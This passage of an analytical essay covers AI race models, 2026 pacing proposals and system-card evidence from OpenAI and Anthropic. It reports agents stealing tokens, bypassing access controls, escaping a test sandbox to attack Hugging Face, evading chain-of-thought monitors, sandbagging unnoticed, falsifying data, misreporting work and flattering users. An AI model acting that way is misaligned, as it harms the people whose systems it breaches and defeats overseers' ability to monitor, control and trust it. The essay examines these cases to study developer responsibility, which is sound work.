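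A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. If μ is small, the teams are close in capability, and one can easily get ahead by dropping its precautions.

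Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same *s*, and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *se*ε/μ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If this comes to 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

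With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, the chance of disaster falls to zero.

If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead, Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking would be worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between them. The second team stops competing when these are equal, which happens when the leader's safety is Δ/*e*. At full enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.1 therefore chooses a safety of 0.1 and causes a disaster nine times out of ten. A lab whose rival is three months behind is in a similar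 position, because its lead limits how cautious it can be without being overtaken.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams can then be careful and still have a good chance of winning, while weak ones take risks in the hope of winning. The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
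|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk throughout the model. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks, and in that case a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At half enmity and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

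Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. But secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that any agreement would need.

In the model, a racing team intends to cut precautions as a means to winning, because the cuts improve its position. A manager who wanted to win this way would have to work out which tests to skip, and would look for more to skip if the rival gained ground. These cuts could cause a disaster that nobody intended. The disaster isn't a means to winning, since the team would gladly take the same position in the race with a perfectly safe AI.

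This would change if enmity rose above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave out. A team would then prefer a disaster to a rival's success. If it expected to lose, a bitter enough rivalry could give it a motive to try to cause one.

### Race models from 2025 and 2026

More recent models examine when competitors would choose to slow down. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop safely earn 59 each. A player who always develops unsafely against a safe one earns 121.6 if no disaster follows, and the safe player earns 5.4. Two unsafe players earn 68 each if they avoid disaster.

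If these two strategies are the only ones available, the game has the same three zones as the game between labs A and B. Unsafe development is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is below about 51.5%, and safe development is the only one when the risk is above about 92%. In between, each player does best by matching the other. This middle zone is far wider than the gap between 100 and 105, because a safe player who falls behind gets almost nothing. Where falling behind is that bad for a safe lab, a lab's choice depends heavily on what it expects its rival to do.

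*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that may differ in capability. Depending on the gap between them and how bad a catastrophe would be, both pause, both race, or both would like to pause but fear that the other will take advantage. If the countries are unequal, there is a fourth possible outcome, in which the leader finds it rational to pause while the laggard keeps racing to catch up. The leader can then avoid contributing to the danger, but the danger remains because the laggard is still racing.

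In the game between A and B, the labs also decide only once. If they decided every few months, each could hold back for as long as the other did. A lab that broke this arrangement would gain 3 at once, but would then get 1.1 instead of 5 in every later round. If we ignore the chance that a disaster ends the game, a lab does better to hold back when it values the next round at least about 43% as much as the present one. But if each lab expects the other to deploy every time, its best reply is still to deploy every time.

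*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies a continuous version of this problem to find out when two profit-maximizing firms could slow down without government intervention. Each firm can choose any speed from a full pause to a flat-out race, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Under the hazard assumptions in one of the paper's main results, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can, so what the firms expect of each other still matters.

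*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to measure how much of the danger comes from the contest between labs. In its calibrated model, the risk of catastrophe is 75% when labs race and 4.1% when they coordinate. Removing the contest for the prize as the first step closes more than nine-tenths of that gap. Requiring every lab to devote a 25% share to safety only lowers the risk to 53.6%. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they fit the point that labs in such models take risks to win the prize and gain nothing from the hazard.

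### Why some industries avoid the race

Carlsmith warns against relying too much on abstract models. He notes that pharmaceutical companies also gain by being first but haven't raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability keep minimum safety standards high enough. He treats whether AI will go the same way as an empirical question, since such mechanisms have failed to deal with climate change.

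The two-lab game suggests how these mechanisms might work. If a court made the lab whose agent caused the disaster pay outsiders more than 62 in compensation, on top of the 40 it already loses, holding would be the better choice whatever the other lab did. A reward for holding, from customers or recruits, would have the same effect if it were certain and worth a little more than 3.1.

Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has, and after a big enough catastrophe there may be no court to order the payment. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that markets and the fear of regulation can make safety profitable, but argues that fierce competition may distort the calculation. It quotes the charter of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in which the company says it is concerned about a late race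 "without time for adequate safety precautions". So at least one leading company saw the danger in advance, but foreseeing it doesn't remove the incentive to race.

### The 2026 proposals to pace development

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about AI systems that may soon automate AI research. They said that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the resulting acceleration. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing it.

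The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories asked only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause. They didn't all agree about slowing down, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He still preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, take a similar view from outside the industry and recommend policies that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

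How much such tools would help depends on the labs' incentives. If each lab would hold as long as the other did, reliable checks on each other could be enough. If each lab loses only 40 in a disaster and they decide only once, checking doesn't help, because a lab that could see its rival holding would still do better by deploying. The labs would then need an agreement that penalizes deploying. If the penalty were certain and greater than 3.1, both would hold, and each would end up with 5 instead of 1.1.

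This also explains how a lab can sincerely ask for a rule that binds everyone, yet keep releasing systems until it gets one. It would rather both labs hold back than both deploy, but it would also rather deploy than hold back alone. But asking for the rule makes it harder for the lab to claim later that it didn't see the danger.

That September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a signatory of the letter, set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that summer. By pacing, he meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, not halting progress.

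Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) observes that this step binds the company making the promise, whereas the other two would also bind its competitors. The first step is a credible signal because the company gives something up to take it, but it doesn't by itself make deploying less profitable for a rival. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when one lab slows to the coordinated level, the others slow only part of the way.

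Embedded evaluators would be most useful for checking that companies were keeping an agreement. Their reports might create a small risk if they revealed how close the competitors were, since in Armstrong's model that knowledge can make the leader less careful. Evaluators could avoid much of this risk by reporting on safety practices but not capabilities.

The second step faces a legal obstacle. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that US antitrust law could treat pacing deals as agreements between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a waiver so that labs could discuss joint limits, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his plan within hours.

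That quick agreement made some people suspicious. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would protect established companies from newcomers. The two-lab game can't be used to answer this objection, because it leaves out both newcomers and customers, who may lose something useful when both labs hold. It does show that the labs could have an honest reason to want a limit, since the risk of disaster is the only thing that makes both holding better for them than both deploying.

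Governments were less receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A larger prize, such as the one Trump describes, makes a larger risk worth taking. If the market in the two-lab game were worth 100 instead of 10, deploying would be the better choice whatever the rival did, unless each lab would lose about 1,000 or more in a disaster. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* adds that an international speed limit would be hard to verify. Unlike missiles, which satellites can count, a data center training a new AI looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

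Amodei returned to the subject on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had encouraged similar steps across the industry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab can still decide how much of its effort to put into research.

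The new essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI systems can build their successors, and limits on the pace of development more generally. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next one, except for safety work, and that regulators could block the training, internal use or release of models that posed an unacceptable risk. These rules would apply to every frontier developer, unlike a promise by one company, so a lab that held back would know that its rivals had to do so too.

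Amodei still thinks competition can improve safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the two-lab game, this would reward holding. He admits that the strategy works best for a leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade, because Anthropic's idea of the top is still far too low and its rivals also end up racing toward superintelligence.

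Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Diario TI notes that Amodei presents such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. His five principles were still only an outline for legislation in early December. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders already had a competing bill, which would ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

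## What developers have known, and what they did

The race models explain why a lab might release a system it fears, but they don't show whether any lab has done so. To find out, we have to look at what a company expected before a particular release, how likely it thought the misbehavior was, and what it did about it. We also have to separate releases from tests, since an agent can do real damage during a test without anyone having decided to release it. Finally, we have to distinguish power seeking from other misbehavior, such as a chatbot flattering its users.

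Much of the evidence comes from the developers themselves, especially from system cards, the reports they publish with new models to describe the models' abilities and faults. A developer that describes a fault in a system card can't later claim that it didn't know about the fault at release.

### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. It also fueled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

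OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's decision to launch an update to GPT-4o. Automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the testers hadn't named it as the problem, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It chose to launch, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

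On this account, OpenAI had a general worry and a vague warning, and nobody connected the two. That looks more like negligence than recklessness. But the account is OpenAI's own, and the company had good reason not to exaggerate what it had known.

The case is also relevant to whether a developer's plan can come to depend on misbehavior. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped weaken the training signal that had limited sycophancy. It then launched the update because trial users liked it. If they liked it partly because it flattered them, the flattery helped the update pass its review, much as stolen logins helped the profitable agent finish more jobs.

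But OpenAI's response suggests that it wasn't relying on the flattery. Once it saw the problem, it withdrew an update that had done well with trial users, and a company that wanted the flattery would have kept it. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, had also discouraged sycophancy before the launch. By Großmann's standard of intentions settled in advance, the sycophancy was therefore unintended, whatever the testers suspected. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, similarly says that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have "unintended side effects".

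OpenAI did not mention a rival as a reason for launching. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking future launches, even if the numbers looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions.

### What OpenAI knew about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had much better evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests for unwanted behavior.

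| Unwanted behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked its action | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked off-limits systems during extremely hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions that it found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in office tasks, with normal instructions about asking permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
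| Did something serious that a user would likely not expect, in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Most of these percentages are weak evidence of how often Astra would misbehave for customers. OpenAI made many of the tests deliberately difficult and ran several of them without the released product's safeguards. For example, the 19% for ignoring barriers comes mainly from low-stakes situations where those safeguards would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts.

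The simulated coding work is the closest to a forecast. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had each model produce a new final turn while another AI simulated the computer's responses. A monitor rated the severity of any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags at this level and Sol 73. Neither received any at level 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

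Some of Astra's level 3 actions closely resemble the thefts in the running case. When a user asked it to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret access token from the service's settings and used it to read messages, which nobody in the conversation had clearly permitted. On another task, it got around an application's access controls after the application had denied its request. On a third, it set up a recurring agent with broader permissions than the job required. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, though less often overall.

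Whether this was power-seeking is debatable. Carlsmith's definition covers active efforts to gain access, and Astra made such efforts. It apparently did so to finish its task, but Carlsmith is concerned precisely with systems that seek power as a means to some other objective. His argument also isn't limited to catastrophic behavior, so the small scale of these actions doesn't rule them out.

It is less clear that the actions came from a problem with Astra's objectives. OpenAI attributes such behavior to both overeagerness to complete the task and a tendency to assume that anything not explicitly forbidden is allowed. Overeagerness sounds like a problem with objectives, because the agent gives too much weight to finishing and too little to staying within its permissions. The tendency to assume permission is more like the trading system's error about a share price, because it leads to a mistaken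 belief about what the user has allowed. The two seem to have combined in Astra's case.

### From a rate to a probability

Carlsmith's footnote concerns a developer who thinks power-seeking is "somewhat or highly likely", while a system card reports the rate of a behavior per task. A low rate per task can still make at least one occurrence very likely over many tasks. Astra's 34 flags in 54,218 tasks amount to about one in every 1,600. If each task independently carried that risk, the chance of at least one flagged action would pass 99% after about 7,300 tasks.

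Real use may differ greatly from OpenAI's internal coding work, and OpenAI warns against treating the simulation as a direct measure of safety outside the company. The monitor could also have missed some actions or flagged harmless ones. But even if the true rate were 100 times lower, the chance of at least one such action in a million tasks would be about 99.8%. Anyone who took the figures seriously could therefore be practically certain that the released model would sometimes act this way, unless the new safeguards stopped it every time.

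Under a literal reading of the definition, the release of Astra looks like a small-scale case of knowing deployment. The developer wanted an agent that stayed within its permissions, knew that Astra sometimes didn't, and released it.

OpenAI did not, however, publish an estimate of the chance that Astra would seek power more seriously by pursuing a broader plan of its own, and it saw no such plan in the 54,218 simulated tasks. That result is reassuring but doesn't rule out the risk. If the tasks were independent and the monitor reliable, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no such plans at a true rate of one in 18,000. That rate is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that OpenAI thought a serious attempt to gain power was likely.

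### Why OpenAI released Astra anyway

OpenAI explained its decision mainly by comparing Astra with Sol. In the system card, it wrote that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions, and that this made the company "confident in still deploying this model to the wider public". The word "still" refers to a problem OpenAI had found. Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, was less revealing than Sol's, and OpenAI's monitors read this reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

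Astra was also much better than Sol at controlling its reasoning. When testers told the models to follow a rule in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of traces of a certain length and Sol in 16.1%. When OpenAI instructed it to, Astra could also underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, disclosed the problem and stressed that the evidence came largely from tests in which the company had told the model to evade monitoring.

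Transformer, a publication about AI, called the combination worrying and quoted OpenAI's admission that if Astra secretly tried to underperform, the company would "likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI looked for the problem and published what it found, so this isn't willful blindness. But it does make the other tests less reassuring, because a developer that is less able to detect misbehavior has less reason to trust a low count.

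Apollo Research, an outside tester that studies deception by AI systems, had similar reservations. It found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

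The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found more serious misbehavior. It gave Astra very difficult security challenges in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to be switched on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against simulated outside software projects, sometimes deceiving the people who ran them. It took such malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and AISI could not yet say how much this influenced Astra's actions.

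Even where Astra did better than Sol, it may not have been safe enough to release. Customers who switched from Sol to Astra for the same work would presumably see fewer unwanted actions. But Astra is also much better at finding and exploiting security flaws, so any single violation could be more serious. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says Astra was the first model to cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. A critic can also point out that OpenAI could have compared releasing Astra with waiting until it had a model whose reasoning was easier to monitor.

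In OpenAI's favor, it added monitoring that could stop an agent mid-task, accepting that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing for this monitoring at about 20%. A lab whose plan relied on an agent exceeding its permissions would have no reason to add it. By Bratman's tests, OpenAI did not intend the misbehavior, even though it knew that some would occur. Under the German test for conditional intent, the monitoring would also be evidence that the company trusted that it could prevent serious harm, though hardly that it trusted Astra never to misbehave.

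OpenAI has since said in general terms that its models fall short of its intentions. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI made "faithfulness to human intent" the foundation of its Model Spec in an October 29 update, and that the company said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version. Part of that gap may exist because OpenAI trained the models before it revised the document.

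### Anthropic's ratings of alignment risk

Anthropic's system cards describe risk partly through overall ratings. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June 30, says the model poses "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports no new concerning alignment properties and notes that Anthropic had rated a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, as very low risk.

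Carlsmith's footnote does not describe a developer who sincerely rates the risk as very low. But people could reasonably read "very low" as anything from one in a hundred to one in a million. For a large enough disaster, that difference could determine whether the release was reckless.

Sonnet 5 was riskier than earlier Sonnet models, but Anthropic still rated its risk very low. In its explanation for Astra, OpenAI emphasized that the new model behaved better than the old one. A model can pass a test of overall risk and fail a comparison with its predecessor, or the reverse, so a company that chose its test after seeing the results could justify almost any release.

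Such ratings depend on the methods used to produce them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong critique of an earlier Anthropic document, praises the card's thoroughness but argues that some of its conclusions are more confident than the methods warrant. It objects that monitors can't detect reasoning a model never writes down, that the card's estimate of how often models recognize tests is too low, and that most of the AI evaluators come from the same family as the model under test and may share its assumptions. The critique doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. But if the critique is right, Anthropic may have sincerely underestimated the risk of models it released, which is a different failing from releasing them despite a high estimate.

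### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills and compromised parts of Hugging Face. This was much more serious than reading a few messages without permission, but it happened in testing. OpenAI ran the evaluation deliberately but had not released the agents to act on Hugging Face's systems. Carlsmith would call this "unintentional deployment".

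It is harder to say how far OpenAI had foreseen such an escape. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, dated from 2023, when many of the concerns were still theoretical. A company can take a scenario seriously enough to write rules for it without thinking it likely in any particular test. OpenAI's statements about the incident include no advance estimate of how likely an escape was.

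After the incident, OpenAI could much less plausibly say it didn't know Sol might behave this way. It built a test modeled on the incident, in which agents working on extremely hard tasks had an opportunity to attack systems outside their assignment. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in about 56% of runs. Customers were already using Sol, so OpenAI made a new decision when it kept Sol available despite this result, as any lab does when it learns of a danger after release and leaves its agent running. In its defense, OpenAI says that the figure doesn't describe normal use and that later tests suggest the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident.

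OpenAI also paused part of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to improve isolation and monitoring, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. On August 7, it told Axios that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

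This slowed Astra but did not stop it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the delay may have been the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns, and notes that OpenAI still expected to release the model. The company restarted its large training run on August 28 and released Astra six days later. OpenAI used the delay to add safeguards, so it isn't evidence of indifference to the danger. But it lasted only a few weeks, so it is weak evidence of how long the company would have waited if the safeguards had been harder to build.

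Anthropic reached a different conclusion that August. In a 186-page report, it said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described there. A few days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The two companies may have had different models, evidence or standards, but outsiders can't tell which from their public statements.

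In September, OpenAI stopped more of its work after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models and later said this had hurt its competitive position. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said it had chosen to pause without knowing whether other labs were applying comparable standards.

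If that is accurate, OpenAI held back alone, which neither lab would do in the two-lab game with the original numbers. OpenAI may have thought it would lose more from a disaster than the labs do in the game. Another possible explanation is that pausing training hurts a company less than cancelling a release, since customers can keep using the existing models.

Anthropic's delay to its next model, which Dario Amodei announced on November 30, also concerns training. He said that no security incident had prompted it. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main purpose was to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time,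 and Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. Dozens of engineers had already moved to work such as safety and monitoring, and the company was moving more than 100 additional employees.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest evidence that foreseen misbehavior can stop a release. OpenAI planned to launch it in October 2026 as part of ChatGPT and Codex, but announced on September 28 that it had shelved those plans. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized task without asking for further instructions.

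Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the new model had improved on "model laziness", including the tendency to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. This improvement may be connected to the model's faults, since an agent that is less willing to give up has more occasions to push past a limit. Jain described safety and alignment as involving "a trade-off" and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

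OpenAI knew before launch that a more persistent agent sometimes exceeded its authority and misreported its work, and it held the agent back. The news came at an awkward time, a day before the company's annual developer conference. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons, and reports that Jain said the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations.

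This makes it hard to argue that competition forces companies to release whatever they have built. But two features of the case limit how far we can generalize from it. First, GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than a month, so OpenAI gave up an improvement but still had a new model to sell. A lab whose only competitive model had the same faults would be under much greater pressure to release it. Second, OpenAI's explanations for releasing GPT-6 Astra and withholding GPT-6.1 Astra fit a rule that, roughly, a new model must behave no worse than the last one, though OpenAI has not said that this is its rule. Such a rule would never require the company to withdraw a model that already misbehaved at a known rate.

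### Why the companies' motives are hard to establish

OpenAI did not say that it released the GPT-4o update or GPT-6 Astra because a rival was close behind, but its silence is only weak evidence that competition played no part. A company that faces lawsuits, regulators and investors has strong reasons not to write that down, and employees may feel competitive pressure without anyone mentioning it when they approve a release.

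Decisions to pause are also hard to interpret. Andrew Freedman, the head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but also argued that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at the time, and a well-publicized pause might reassure some investors while worrying others. UA.News points out that Amodei's November essay was his first major piece since Anthropic went public. None of this shows that the stated reasons were insincere, since a company can pause both because it is worried and because pausing helps it keep its staff.

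The public record is also selective. We hear about a cancelled model if the company announces it or somebody leaks the story. If staff warned about a risk and managers overruled them, we may hear nothing unless something goes wrong. We therefore can't use public cases to estimate how often companies release systems despite serious warnings.

To show that competition drove a particular release, we would need the estimates staff made at the time, the options managers considered, and some sign that they would have waited if the rival had been further behind. A memo with the line "we have to launch before they do" would be strong evidence of the motive for the release, but it wouldn't show that anyone wanted the agent to steal credentials.

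### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Companies have been more open about competition in their general policies. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

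OpenAI's reason is that a rival's careless release raises the risk in the world and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. This argument is stronger for misuse than for misalignment. If a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, restricting a similar model may prevent little harm. But an agent that seeks power adds danger whatever other companies' agents are doing. In the two-lab game, B's deployment only lowered the extra risk from A's agent from 5 percentage points to 4.75. A lab would find it hard to show that relaxing controls on its own agent's behavior would barely change the overall risk.

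When OpenAI released Astra, it said the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", instead of relying on the clause. It had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, so the 2025 version of the clause may be changed or removed.

Anthropic made a larger change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could be less safe.

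This policy resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows. It also leaves much to judgment. The lab in the running case is three months ahead, and it could call that lead significant or insignificant depending on whether it wanted to pause. A company that is behind would have the least reason to pause, even if its system were more dangerous than the leader's.

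A company that follows either policy has decided in advance how rivals' conduct will affect its precautions. This isn't a plan for an AI system to misbehave, and the company would presumably be glad if the precautions turned out to be unnecessary. But the policies make it harder for a company to claim that it released a risky system without thinking about the risk. A lab that relaxed its safeguards under OpenAI's clause would have to say so publicly, leaving a record of what it knew and why it went ahead. If its agent then sought power, people could still disagree about whether the lab had intended this, but the lab could hardly deny that it had knowingly accepted a weaker defense against it.

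Companies can do more than the policies require, as Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's September pause show. OpenAI now argues for common standards that would require every developer to prove it had adequate safeguards before its models crossed a set capability threshold. InfoCom notes that the proposal doesn't say how anyone would enforce the limits. Until someone enforces them, a company that takes longer over its safeguards still has to decide how much of its lead to give up.

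## Whether double effect permits releasing the system anyway

A harm can be unintended and still be wrong to cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of treating the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. A doctor who did this might aim only to relieve the pain, and the patient's death would not help relieve it, but giving the drug would still be wrong. Similarly, a lab that shows it did not intend its agent's thefts still has to show that it was entitled to release an agent that might commit them.

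The doctrine of double effect sets out when a person may cause a harm as a side effect. In a standard version from 1949, the Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan gave four conditions:

1. The action is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is "a proportionately grave reason for permitting the evil effect".

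Double effect permits an action only if it meets all four conditions. *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness* (Cataldo, 2022) traces this requirement to an older Catholic idea that a single defect is enough to make an act bad.

### The first three conditions

Releasing software is ordinary for a company, so the lab in the running case will usually meet the condition about the action itself. It could fail that condition if the release involved a lie. Lying is one of Cataldo's examples of an act with a moral character of its own, like theft or murder. If the lab tells customers that its agent always stays within its permissions while estimating the risk at 20%, the traditional doctrine rules out the release, however useful the agent is.

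By Bratman's tests, the reluctant lab also meets the condition about intention. It doesn't intend even to expose people to a risk, because although it needs the release, its plan would work better if the release were perfectly safe. A critic might disagree, citing the Stanford Encyclopedia's point about surgeons. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation doesn't intend the patient's death, but does intend to impose a risk of death, because the operation is how the surgeon hopes to save the patient from a greater danger.

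The reluctant lab meets the condition about means, but the profitable lab fails it because it relies on stolen logins for part of its fees. In the traditional Catholic version of double effect, no benefit can make up for that failure. In Quinn's version, which is not absolute, the profitable lab would need a stronger justification than the reluctant one.

Whether the reluctant lab may release the system therefore depends only on whether its reason is grave enough and, in some versions of the doctrine, on what it does to reduce the harm.

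### Whether staying ahead is a grave enough reason

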